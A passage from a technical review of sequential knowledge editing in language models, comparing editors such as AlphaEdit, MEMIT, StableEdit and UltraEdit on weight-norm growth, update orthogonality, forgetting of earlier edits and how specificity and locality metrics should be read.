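Their experiments are more informative. They applied all four methods to a history-agnostic version of AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, with one CounterFact edit per update. Trimming updates delayed collapse by a few hundred edits at most, whereas accounting for earlier edits kept the model usable for thousands. Stronger trimming protected unrelated facts better but made the edits less successful. Adding trimming to history-regularized AlphaEdit helped only marginally. In the *BetaEdit* experiments, RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit achieved 84% to 90% efficacy after 300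 CounterFact edits to the same model, but all three had fallen to zero by 5,000.

*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* reports a more favourable result, with SPHERE improving editing performance over the best baseline by an average of 16.41% on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The results need not conflict, because delaying a rapid decline in an editor's scores by a few hundred edits can produce a large advantage at a fixed point in the sequence.

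### When growth feeds on itself

The weights of a failing model can grow much faster than any of the three bounds suggests. With history-regularized MEMIT, their norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as the edits began to fail. Liu and colleagues explain that this does not contradict their theorem, because $C_r$ and $C_k$ can increase with the weights and are then no longer constants. If each update adds 0.1% of the *original* norm in the same direction as the weights, the norm after 10,000 updates is 11 times its starting value, but it is about 22,000 times its starting value if each update adds 0.1% of the *current* norm.

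Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*, trace this feedback to the requested values. For a ROME-style edit that fits its request exactly, with no correction for the covariance of old keys, expanding the square gives

$$\|W_n\|_F^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|_F^2 + \frac{\|v_n\|^2 - \|W_{n-1}k_n\|^2}{\|k_n\|^2}.$$

The weights grow whenever the requested value is longer than the present output. In Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the average squared length of both rose roughly in a straight line with the squared norm of the weights, and the line for requested values was steeper. Larger weights therefore produced longer requests, which enlarged the weights further. If $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ are the two slopes and $K$ is the average of $1/\|k\|^2$, each edit multiplies the expected squared norm by about

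$$1 + K(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) > 1,$$

apart from an added constant. Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that growth is exponential, and the measured norms fit this well. The conclusion depends on the fitted lines, however, so the formula describes these editors on these models and is not a law for every sequence of edits.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured the growth on Llama-3-8B with 100 edits per update. After 10,000 edits, the norms of the edited matrices had risen more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit. They argue that larger weights give the edited layers more influence on the final output, which makes the edits succeed but outweighs information from the rest of the model. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) also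 found that norms rose with every editing method it covers and with fine-tuning of a few layers. But it reports that the activation vectors after the edited layers became shorter, which is hard to reconcile with those layers having more influence on the output.

### Does it suffice to control size?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose Norm-Anchor Scaling, which gives every requested value the same length. Before editing, they make 1,000 trial edits on the original model to measure the typical length, which is about 5.3 for Llama-3-8B and 63 for GPT-J. During the sequence, the editor finds each value as usual and then rescales it to that length. This sets $s_{\text{new}}$ to zero, so the multiplier becomes $1 - Ks_{\text{old}}$, which was below 1 in their experiments. The expected norm of the weights then approaches a limit, so the total weight change can't grow forever.

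They applied all 20,877 edits in their CounterFact stream, one per update. They considered a model collapsed at the first checkpoint where the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity fell below 60%. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B: collapse without, with scaling | GPT-J: collapse without, with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400, 1,500 edits | 1,600, 3,200 edits |
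| PRUNE | 400, 1,500 edits | 1,600, 3,200 edits |
| RECT | 400, 1,400 edits | 2,800, 4,800 edits |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 edits, none | 17,000 edits, none |

Controlling size by scaling helps every editor, but it isn't enough for MEMIT. AlphaEdit without scaling outlasts MEMIT with scaling on both models, probably because AlphaEdit protects the keys of earlier edits, though its projector may also contribute. AlphaEdit with scaling lasts longest. At the end of the edit sequence on Llama-3-8B, scaling raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 66.3% to 98.0% on CounterFact and from 22.3% to 93.2% on ZsRE.

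The method had less to improve where AlphaEdit was still working. On Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact efficacy rose from 84.6% to 90.4%, but generalization fell from 58.4% to 55.1% and ZsRE efficacy fell from 97.3% to 96.8%. The method seems to help mainly by preventing collapse.

The scaling preserves the direction of the requested value. It can still change the direction of the update, contrary to Liu, Zhu and colleagues' description, because the update depends on the difference between that value and the layer's present output. The test therefore does not isolate the effect of update size. Suppose the layer returns $(4,0)$, the editor requests $(4,3)$, and the fixed length is 2.5. The scaled request is $(2,1.5)$, so the correction changes from $(0,3)$ to $(-2,1.5)$, which is 53 degrees from the original. The correction now also shortens an output that had grown too long. Part of the benefit may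 therefore come from undoing earlier drift, as with the batch-equivalent rule, rather than from making updates smaller.

ENCORE, an editor by Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, controls size in two other ways. It penalizes the norm of the edited weights, and it stops searching for a value once the new answer is the most probable one in every context used for the search. On Llama-3-8B, the early stop lowered the average probability of AlphaEdit's new answers from 0.75 to 0.33, compared with 0.49 for facts the unedited model already knew. These weaker edits also lasted better. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 88.4% of cases, up from 72.7% without the early stop.

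These controls also have limits. Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran ENCORE on 32,541 WikiBigEdit facts, one per update. It collapsed at around 25,000 edits and finished with 4.8% efficacy, compared with 76.8% when they added Norm-Anchor Scaling. ENCORE's norm penalty evidently did not stop the feedback from the requested values.

Two total weight changes of equal norm can also do different amounts of damage. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse in Llama-3-8B to cumulative changes in the dominant singular directions of the weights, the directions along which a matrix stretches its inputs most. General abilities depend strongly on these directions. Limiting only the norm of the total change does not prevent it from falling entirely in these directions, and neither does making the updates orthogonal to one another.

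## Is orthogonality what keeps these editors stable?

Ma and colleagues tested their theorem by recording the norm of every update and the cosine between each update and the one before it. They measured the cosines only on GPT-J, which they edited with StableEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit on ZsRE, FEVER, WikiBigEdit and UltraEditBench, with and without lifelong normalization. The cosines stayed close to zero with normalization for all three editors on all four datasets, but moved far from zero without it. StableEdit's cosines were near zero from the first updates, while UltraEdit's took longer to settle. Ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't normalize gradients, also produced cosines far from zero.

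Ma and colleagues recorded norms on GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. With normalization, the norms stayed in a moderate range on both models, and StableEdit's drifted downwards on Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit's updates to Llama-3-8B grew steadily. When Ma and colleagues removed normalization, the norms fell almost to zero.

Updates to a matrix this large would have cosines near zero by chance, so the informative result is that the cosines moved away from zero without normalization. But the updates also shrank to almost nothing in those runs, which makes it hard to tell what effect the change in angle had.

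### What happened without normalization

Ma and colleagues tested how normalization affects performance by removing it from StableEdit and editing Mistral-7B with WikiBigEdit. They describe the result as a dramatic collapse on all five measures. The table compares the results with those of the unedited model.

| Mistral-7B on WikiBigEdit | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Persona questions | Two-fact questions |
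|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableEdit | 78.90% | 72.57% | 47.36% | 63.96% | 37.22% |
| StableEdit without normalization | 39.13% | 38.18% | 41.61% | 35.55% | 29.94% |
| Unedited model | 39.14% | 38.21% | 41.62% | 35.54% | 29.93% |

The last two rows differ by at most 0.03 points, or about five questions in 17,000. By contrast, Mistral-7B collapsed after the same edits with MEMIT, scoring zero on every measure. Without normalization, StableEdit left the model practically unedited, so it had no edits to forget.

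The step size explains why. In these experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the gradients' running covariance was between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$, so the gradients typically deviated from their mean by 0.01 or less along any direction. Whitening rescales these deviations to about 1, making them at least 100 times longer. The step size of $10^{-6}$ suits gradients of that length. If the raw gradients also have a small mean, using them with the same step size will produce updates far too short to change an answer.

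Gu and colleagues' earlier test has the same problem. Without normalization, UltraEdit's average efficacy on ZsRE was 36.2%, almost the same as the 36.1% that unedited Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-J average on these questions. Gu and colleagues probably used these three models, since UltraEdit's normal scores average 84.5% in both papers. The 1.1% they measured with frozen statistics does reflect damage, because it is far below the unedited score. But frozen statistics can make updates too large as well as point them in the wrong direction.

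These tests show that the editors need normalization to write facts at their usual step size. To test whether aligned updates cause forgetting, one would have to remove normalization and raise the step size until the updates regained their normal length. Ma and colleagues do not report such a run. If new edits succeeded in that run but earlier ones disappeared, alignment would be a much more plausible cause of the forgetting.

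### What the cosines leave out

A sequence of 200 updates contains 19,900 pairs, of which only 199 are neighbours. If the updates alternate between two perpendicular directions, the cosine between neighbours is always zero, but in about half of all pairs both updates point in the same direction.

The norm of the total weight change is an easy way to check the net overlap across all pairs of updates. For 200 updates of length 1, the total has length 14.1 if there is no net overlap. A total length of 20 means the average cosine between pairs is 0.005, which would be too small to see on a plot of cosines between neighbouring updates.

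The cosines are also a poor measure of overlap with earlier keys. Normalization acts only on an update's output directions, so removing normalization should change the cosines mainly through the outputs.

### Normalizing editors that fail

MEND and MALMEN also use lifelong normalization but still fail. Ma and colleagues attribute these failures to the editors' hypernetworks, which learned to edit one fixed model. They conclude that normalization is necessary but not sufficient, and that the rest of the editor must also stay calibrated as the model changes.

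MALMEN's results only partly fit this explanation. On Llama-3-8B, it reached 95.0% efficacy after 20,000 FEVER edits, about the same as UltraEdit's 95.4%, but only 3.9% after 20,000 ZsRE edits. FEVER edits require only a true-or-false judgement, so an outdated hypernetwork may still work for them.

MALMEN is also a useful test of the theory. Like RLEdit, it passes normalized gradients through a hypernetwork and then solves a regression, so the theorem's extension to hypernetworks should apply to both. If MALMEN's updates are nearly orthogonal even when it fails, orthogonality is not enough for stability. If its updates are not nearly orthogonal, either the theorem's assumptions fail for MALMEN or its hypernetwork puts back a shared direction that normalization had removed.

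### Explanations without orthogonality

Normalization may work mainly by controlling the size of updates. In StableEdit, the target output change for an edit has length $\gamma\|\tilde h\|^2\|\tilde g\|$, where $\tilde h$ is the normalized key and $\tilde g$ is the normalized gradient. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, $\|\tilde h\|^2$ is about 14,336 and $\|\tilde g\|$ is about 64, so with $\gamma = 10^{-6}$ the target change typically has length 0.9. This length stays roughly the same even if the raw gradients gradually grow or shrink. Norm-Anchor Scaling, the method of *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), similarly prevents growing weights from producing ever larger target changes.

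Measurements of weight growth can't show whether stability depends on the size of the updates or their alignment. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrix rose with every edit when the editor was MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Updates that all point in one direction would cause this growth, but so would updates at right angles to the current weights. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in Cai and Cao's experiment O-Edit+ preserved about three times as many edits as cruder methods with the same total weight change.

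Whitening also improves the conditioning of the updates, so the editor can write facts that depend on weak gradient directions. Final efficacy doesn't distinguish facts the editor never wrote from facts the model forgot, since both count as wrong answers. One could separate this benefit from the effect of removing the shared direction by running the editor with rescaling alone and with centring alone, using step sizes that give equal update norms.

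Another possible explanation is that durable editors deviate less at each step from the batch solution that Liu and colleagues treat as optimal. Staying close to that solution can require updates that are not orthogonal. This explanation is hard to apply to UltraEdit, whose objective includes no earlier keys to keep it near the batch solution.

Some errors come from an editor's implementation rather than from the angle between successive updates. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) cites evidence that ROME's collapses come partly from its use of two different kinds of key vector.

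Stability may also depend more on whether updates avoid the original model's important directions than on whether they are orthogonal to one another. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* introduces REVIVE, a filter that removes the parts of an update that interfere with the dominant singular directions of the pretrained weights. The paper reports that REVIVE substantially improves editing and better preserves general abilities, without requiring updates to be orthogonal to each other.

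### The best case for orthogonality

Ma and colleagues' strongest argument is that one mechanism explains several observations. Their theory predicts cosines near zero with normalization and a shared direction without it, and they found this pattern with three editors on four datasets. It also predicts that a warm-up helps, and StableEdit reaches near-zero cosines sooner than UltraEdit and usually scores higher. With fine-tuning, alignment coincided with damage to the model. After 20,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-J, accuracy on unrelated questions had fallen from 27.3% to 2.6%.

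The cosine between updates does not explain differences among the durable editors, so it could at most separate them from the fragile ones. On GPT-J, all three normalized editors had cosines near zero, but their efficacy on ZsRE ranged from 72.7% for RLEdit to 82.1% for StableEdit. Fine-tuning also differs from these editors in many ways besides the angle between its updates.

Liu and colleagues' experiments with a regularly refreshed projector provide better support, but for input-side orthogonality, which Ma and colleagues did not measure.

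### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would hold the size of the updates and the success of new edits constant, vary only the overlap with earlier keys, and count how many earlier edits are lost. This is mathematically possible. An update $\Delta = ru^\top$ with $u^\top k = 1$ has norm $\|r\|\|u\|$, changes the output for the new key $k$ by $r$, and changes the output for an earlier key $k'$ by $r\,(u^\top k')$. Let $k = (1,0,0)$ and $k' = (0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. Three choices of $u$ give the following results.

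| Input direction $u$ | Change for the new key | Norm of the update | Shift for the earlier key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,-0.75,\,0.66)$ | $r$ | $1.41\,\|r\|$ | $0$ |
| $(1,\,0,\,1)$ | $r$ | $1.41\,\|r\|$ | $0.6\,r$ |
| $(1,\,0.75,\,0.66)$ | $r$ | $1.41\,\|r\|$ | $1.2\,r$ |

A real layer has thousands of input dimensions, so an experimenter could do this for many earlier keys at once. They would also need to keep the disturbance to ordinary text constant by choosing only directions with the same value of $u^\top Cu$, where $C$ is the covariance of keys from Wikipedia. Otherwise one version might do more damage to the rest of the model.

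Each version would apply the same edits in the same order. The experimenter would test each edit immediately after writing it and again at the end, counting it as forgotten only if it worked at first and later failed. If input-side overlap causes forgetting, the number of forgotten edits should rise from the first version to the third. If only size matters, the number should be about the same in all three.

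Many different output vectors produce the same answer, so an experimenter could test the Frobenius cosine separately by choosing among them. This choice would change the angle between $r$ and earlier corrections without changing $u$. The experiment should include both single edits and batches of 100, because corrections can cancel within a batch.

### The closest existing experiments

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, tested whether a shared direction causes forgetting. They fine-tuned the language model OLMo 2 1B on new facts, which sharply reduced its recall of CounterFact facts it could recall before. Removing the largest singular component from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, but removing a random rank-one matrix of the same norm had no effect.

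In their simplified model of memory, all keys share a component whose squared length is $\alpha$, and a gradient step on new facts shifts the output for every old key by about $-\alpha$ times the average gradient. The centring step in lifelong normalization subtracts this average. The shift is small even without centring when the new answers are spread across the whole vocabulary, so centring should matter most for edits whose answers have something in common.

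The size of the update could still be a factor in this experiment. Suppose the largest component contains half of an update's squared length. Removing it leaves half, while subtracting an unrelated random matrix with the same norm as that component increases the squared length to about 1.5 times the original. Palit and colleagues therefore matched the size of what they subtracted, but not the size of the remaining update. Shrinking the whole update to the same final norm would be a better control. They found, however, that the modified model recalled more old facts than the ordinary one at equal accuracy on new facts, so it was not simply learning less. The model also still slowly lost individual facts after they removed the shared direction.

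The evidence on key overlap comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the place names combined parts of real city names, such as "Bergadena", while others were random identifiers. In two intermediate conditions, they replaced one or two tokens of the mixed names with random ones. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities.

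| Invented names | Cosine with real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Mixed city names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model learned the new facts completely with both mixed names and random identifiers, so differences in learning can't explain the difference in forgetting. With one million facts, the drop was 39 points for mixed names and at most 4 points for random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues explain the disturbance to an old fact as the product of a term for the answers and the overlap between keys. The disturbance from a rank-one edit factors the same way.

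Kaplan and colleagues also penalized the distance of the weights from an earlier snapshot of the model. Forgetting stayed near 10 points unless the penalty was strong enough to impair learning, which is evidence against the total size of the weight change as the main cause of forgetting. The experiment comes close to the decisive one, but the old facts came from pretraining rather than earlier edits, and update norms were not equalized across the four kinds of name. Even the random identifiers had a cosine of 0.45 with real cities, so forgetting can be slight when keys are far from orthogonal.

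*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) directly tests orthogonality between successive updates. The experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and adds to it a trained product $BA$ of two thin matrices. The rows of $A$ are the update's input directions. O-LoRA, an extension of LoRA, penalizes overlap between the rows of a new $A$ and those of earlier ones. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts, one after another, with and without this penalty.

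The penalty reduced the average overlap between input subspaces from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions that required the model to apply earlier facts or combine them with other knowledge, accuracy was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The researchers did not regard this as an established improvement because they had only three runs per condition.

A simple explanation for this null result is that the adapters were already nearly as separate as random ones before the penalty. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of the model's 2,560 input dimensions have an expected overlap of 16/2,560, or about 0.0063. A new adapter can also respond to an old fact's key even if its input directions differ from the old adapter's. The experiment shows that substantial forgetting can occur even when updates are nearly orthogonal, but it didn't vary their overlap with the earlier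 keys.

The training examples for later facts made a much larger difference. Accuracy on an earlier fact was about 46% when later facts came with varied examples, compared with about 8% when they came with repetitions of one sentence. O'Neill and colleagues caution that repetition also produces larger weight changes. Some forgotten facts had left clear traces. When the model failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had originally gained, and most wrong answers contained material from later facts. This would fit a shared shift towards newer answers, like the one in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

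Other adapter studies tested whole tasks instead of single facts. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, compared LoRA with O-LoRA on ten successive image-classification tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 13.5 points with LoRA and 12.9 with O-LoRA, a difference easily explained by chance. The angles between task subspaces were about 60 degrees with both methods, so O-LoRA did not create the separation that the comparison was meant to test. In Steele's fitted formula, forgetting increases as subspaces become more separate, perhaps because more dissimilar tasks are harder to retain. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that varying an orthogonality penalty hardly changed the similarity between tasks' internal representations. It attributes LoRA's advantage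 mainly to the frozen original weights.

*Brainstacks* (2026) reports a small positive result from strict projection. It compares adapters trained for successive subject areas on TinyLlama, a small language model, with and without projecting each new adapter away from earlier ones. After training on code, the loss on chat data was 1.477 with projection and 1.507 without. After further training on mathematics, the gap widened, with losses of 1.778 and 1.839. Projection can also shorten updates, so without matched norms this benefit could come from their direction, their size or both.

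## Do edited models keep earlier edits and unrelated abilities?

The length of an editing run depends on whether one counts edits or updates. Ma and colleagues put 100 edits into each update, so their standard run of 20,000 edits changes the weights only 200 times, and their longest run, of two million edits, changes them 20,000 times. In their work on batch-equivalent editing, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits in 10,000 updates, which is half as many edits as Ma and colleagues' standard run but 50 times as many updates. Neither count fully measures difficulty, because each later update can disturb an earlier edit, and an update that carries 100 edits has to fit 100 facts at once.

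Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who introduced Norm-Anchor Scaling, also made one edit per update, as did Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*. Their editing method, KDE, leaves the model's original weights unchanged, as WISE does. It writes new facts into a copy of one weight matrix, and a switch selects either the copy or the original for each prompt.

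| Editor | Model and dataset | Edits | Updates | Edited questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 20,000 | 200 | 0.1% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 20,000 | 200 | 86.1% |
| UltraEdit | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 20,000 | 200 | 90.1% |
| RLEdit | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 20,000 | 200 | 91.1% |
| StableEdit | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 20,000 | 200 | 90.6% |
| UltraEdit | Llama-3-8B, WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 5,000 | 69.0% |
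| StableEdit | Llama-3-8B, WikiBigEdit | 500,000 | 5,000 | 72.4% |
| UltraEdit, RLEdit, StableEdit | Llama-3-8B, UltraEditBench | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | Stable from 50,000 edits on |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 10,000 | 10,000 | 91.3% |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | Qwen3-8B, ZsRE | 10,000 | 10,000 | 90.9% |
| RLEdit | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | About 19,000 | About 19,000 | 22.3% |
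| UltraEdit | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | About 19,000 | About 19,000 | 77.6% |
| RLEdit | Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | About 19,000 | About 19,000 | 81.6% |
| WISE | Llama-2-7B, ZsRE | 5,000 | 5,000 | 54% |
| KDE | Llama-2-7B, ZsRE | 5,000 | 5,000 | 81% |

The rows with 100 edits per update come from Ma and colleagues. The runs of 10,000 and 6,000 single edits come from Liu and colleagues; those of about 19,000 come from Liu, Zhu and colleagues; and those of 5,000 come from Xu and colleagues.

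The two single-edit results for RLEdit contradict each other. With the same model and dataset, accuracy was 0% after 6,000 updates in one experiment and 81.6% after about 19,000 in the other. Single edits therefore can't fully explain the collapse in the first experiment. RLEdit requires training a hypernetwork first, so differences in that training or in other settings may explain the gap.

AlphaEdit's scores also don't consistently rise or fall with the number of updates. On Llama-3-8B, it did far better with 200 large updates than with 19,000 single ones. But on Qwen2.5-7B it scored 16.3% in Ma and colleagues' batched run and 97.3% in Liu, Zhu and colleagues' run of single edits, and on GPT-J it scored 50.2% and 86.1%. The unedited models score almost the same in both papers, so the scoring rule probably doesn't explain these differences. Because the same editor's score can differ by 81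 points between papers, comparing editors across papers is unreliable.

### Edits that survive long sequences

Ma and colleagues tested 20,000 edits (about 17,000 for WikiBigEdit) on four models and four datasets. StableEdit's efficacy ranged from 69.0% to 99.1%. MEMIT never exceeded 5.5% and was usually below 1%. AlphaEdit scored zero on all four datasets with Mistral-7B, while on Llama-3-8B it scored 86.1% on ZsRE, 63.2% on WikiBigEdit and about 5% on the other two.

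For WikiBigEdit they also report results after 500,000 edits.

| Model | UltraEdit: 17,000 edits, 500,000 edits | StableEdit: 17,000 edits, 500,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.0%, 71.8% | 78.9%, 74.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6%, 69.0% | 81.2%, 72.4% |
| GPT-J | 73.8%, 66.5% | 75.1%, 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4%, 62.7% | 69.0%, 69.2% |

Scores fell by at most 11 percentage points with almost 30 times as many edits. The longer runs include many questions that the shorter ones do not, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

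On UltraEditBench, the scores for UltraEdit, RLEdit and StableEdit stayed stable between 50,000 and two million edits. If each score covers all the edits made so far, the models cannot have kept only a fixed number of edits. A model that kept only its latest 50,000 would have forgotten 97.5% of all its edits by the end, and its score would have fallen almost to the unedited model's.

The CounterFact success rate of Liu and colleagues' batch-equivalent version of MEMIT declined slowly on Qwen3-8B, from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 95.7% after 5,000 and 91.3% after 10,000. If each score covers all earlier edits, 12 edits were failing after the first 1,000, 693 after 9,000 and 870 after 10,000. The last thousand edits therefore added 177 failures, about 15 times as many as the first thousand, even though the success rate fell steadily by about one point per thousand edits. These failures could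 be old edits that stopped working or new edits that never worked.

### The oldest edits

An average over all edits doesn't show which ones failed. StableEdit's 74.5% on Mistral-7B after 500,000 edits could result from failures spread evenly across the edits or from the complete loss of the oldest quarter. This matters because the oldest edits are the most exposed to interference from later ones.

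Xu and colleagues retested the first 50 edits after 3,000 edits. With WISE, the share of correct answers on those 50 had dropped by 36% since those edits were made, and the score on paraphrases by 33%. With KDE, the drops were 11% and 12%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that early knowledge degrades most, but their averages don't clearly support this. WISE answered 94% of edited ZsRE questions correctly after 10 edits and 90% after 100, so it probably scored about 92% on the first 50 when they were new. A drop of 36% would leave 56% if measured in percentage points or 59% if relative, close to WISE's average of 58% over all 3,000 edits. For KDE, the same estimate gives about 88% for the first 50, compared with an overall average of 89%.

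The oldest edits therefore seem to have survived about as well as the average edit with both editors. This comparison assumes that the test used Llama-2-7B, as the averages did, and a sample of 50 is small. If the comparison holds, many newer edits must also have been failing, some perhaps immediately because the editor could no longer write them properly. Scoring each edit when it is new and again at the end would separate these immediate failures from forgetting.

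To protect the inputs of earlier edits, KDE stores the main directions of the keys after each edit and removes them from later gradients, as gradient projection memory does. Removing this projection lowered the share of correct answers after 1,000 edits from 95% to 75%. The comparison changes only one component, so it is good evidence that input-side projection makes edits last, at least when they are stored in a separate memory.

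The number of input directions limits how many edits can be made this way. KDE stored an average of nine directions per edit over the first 1,000 edits, or about 9,000 of the 11,008 input directions in Llama-2-7B, which left about 2,000 for the next 4,000 edits. KDE's score fell from 95% after 1,000 edits to 89% after 3,000 and 81% after 5,000, as one would expect if later edits had fewer unused directions available.

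Keeping an old edit is also not always right. Xu and colleagues illustrate interference with two successive edits about the body of water beside Smith Mountain Dam. The first edit gives it as the Swan River, and the second as the Smith River. Other editors leave the model answering "Smithan River", while KDE preserves "Swan River" for the earlier wording. But both edits use the same question in different words, so if the second is a correction, the model should no longer answer "Swan River".

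### Stable benchmarks and changed answers

Ma and colleagues tracked five GLUE tasks on Llama-3-8B during 30,000 edits. StableEdit kept scores close to those of the unedited model throughout. UltraEdit and RLEdit also largely preserved them, while the other editors' scores fell rapidly. The 30,000 edits were made in 300 updates, so these results don't show whether general abilities survive the 20,000 updates of the longest run.

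Editing GPT-J and Mistral-7B with StableEdit or UltraEdit only slightly changed the models' internal states on 1,000 unrelated factual prompts. RLEdit changed them noticeably, especially in Mistral-7B. It also lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions from 48.1% to 30.7%, although it did not cause a general collapse.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tracked GLUE scores over 20,877 single CounterFact edits. Models edited with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related editors lost nearly all of the abilities GLUE tests within about 4,000 edits. With Norm-Anchor Scaling added to AlphaEdit, most scores stayed stable to the end, but the paraphrase-recognition score fell noticeably. They did not plot results for UltraEdit or RLEdit.

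Liu and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B's general abilities and its answers to neighbouring prompts, such as questions about other linebackers after an edit about one linebacker. They call the score on neighbouring prompts locality. The results on CounterFact were as follows.

| Edits and updates | Locality | MMLU | Film reviews (SST) | Acceptable English (CoLA) | Inference between statements (NLI) |
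|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 72.5% | 83.0% | 71.5% | 83.5% |
| 5,000 | 9.9% | 72.5% | 84.0% | 72.0% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 70.5% | 81.5% | 72.0% | 80.5% |

All the ability scores are multiples of half a percent, so each test probably had 200 questions. The two-point drop on MMLU would then be a net loss of four correct answers. With ZsRE edits, the MMLU score stayed between 73.5% and 75.5% for the first 9,000 edits, then fell by 4.5 points over the last thousand. Changes of this size are difficult to distinguish from chance in such a small test.

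A locality score of 11.3% doesn't necessarily mean severe damage, because even an undamaged model may score poorly. Liu and colleagues describe locality as the share of prompts on which the model keeps its original output. By that definition, an editor that doesn't change the weights should score close to 100%. Yet GRACE and SERAC, which store edits in an external memory, both scored only 21.6% on Llama-3-8B. The test therefore apparently measures how often the model's top prediction is the dataset's true answer, which is rare even for the unedited Llama-3-8B. On that model, a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits, so it did little damage by this measure.

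Liu and colleagues give no score for the unedited Qwen3-8B, so the damage from its first 1,000 edits is unknown. After that, locality fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, a loss of more than a fifth of the neighbouring answers the model still gave correctly at 1,000 edits. Its benchmark scores barely changed over the same period.

An edit can change related facts while leaving unrelated abilities intact because an update changes outputs most for prompts whose keys overlap with the edited key. Suppose an edit changes a player's position from linebacker to goaltender by raising the model's score for "goaltender" by 4. If another linebacker's key receives a fifth of the correction, that player's score for "goaltender" rises by 0.8, which is enough to change the answer if "linebacker" led by only 0.5. If a film review's key receives a hundredth of the correction, the score for "goaltender" rises by 0.04,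 which doesn't affect whether the model labels the review "positive" or "negative".

The benchmarks also offer only two or four answer choices, so a model can assign the right answer a somewhat lower probability and still rank it first. When the model is tested on a fact, it has to rank the right word above every other word in the vocabulary.

### What specificity measures

Edited models often score higher on specificity than the unedited model, although specificity is meant to show whether a model has kept its unrelated knowledge. The table gives Ma and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B before editing and after 20,000 edits with StableEdit (17,000 for WikiBigEdit).

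| Dataset | Edited questions: before, after | Unrelated questions: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 44.5%, 87.4% | 48.1%, 50.3% |
| WikiBigEdit | 39.1%, 78.9% | 41.6%, 47.4% |
| UltraEditBench | 30.8%, 85.0% | 31.1%, 68.4% |
| FEVER | 0.4%, 98.4% | 2.0%, 83.9% |

These increases probably occur because the edits teach the model how to answer, since a model can't retain knowledge it never had. On FEVER, the unedited model scores 2%, far below what guessing between the two labels, true and false, would give, so it presumably didn't answer in the expected form. Thousands of examples would correct this for both edited and unrelated claims. In UltraEditBench, the edits may teach the model to give short answers of the right kind.

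Improvement on unrelated questions also affects how to interpret efficacy. On UltraEditBench, the score on edited questions rose by 54 points and the score on unrelated questions by 37. More than two thirds of the gain on edited questions might therefore be general improvement, with the other 17 points specific to the edited facts. This estimate is rough because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. On ZsRE, where the score on unrelated questions rose by only two points, nearly all of the gain seems specific to the edits.

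FEVER provides strong evidence of stored edits despite its high specificity. The editing version assigns each claim a random label, so a model that had learned only the form of the answer would be right half the time. To reach 98.4%, StableEdit must have stored about 97% of the labels and guessed the other 3%, getting half of those right.

A rise in specificity can hide forgetting. If a model answers 40 of 100 unrelated questions correctly before editing and 48 afterwards, it may have kept all 40 and gained 8, or lost 20 and gained 28. To measure retention, one would have to take only the questions that the unedited model answered correctly and count how many the edited model still answers correctly.

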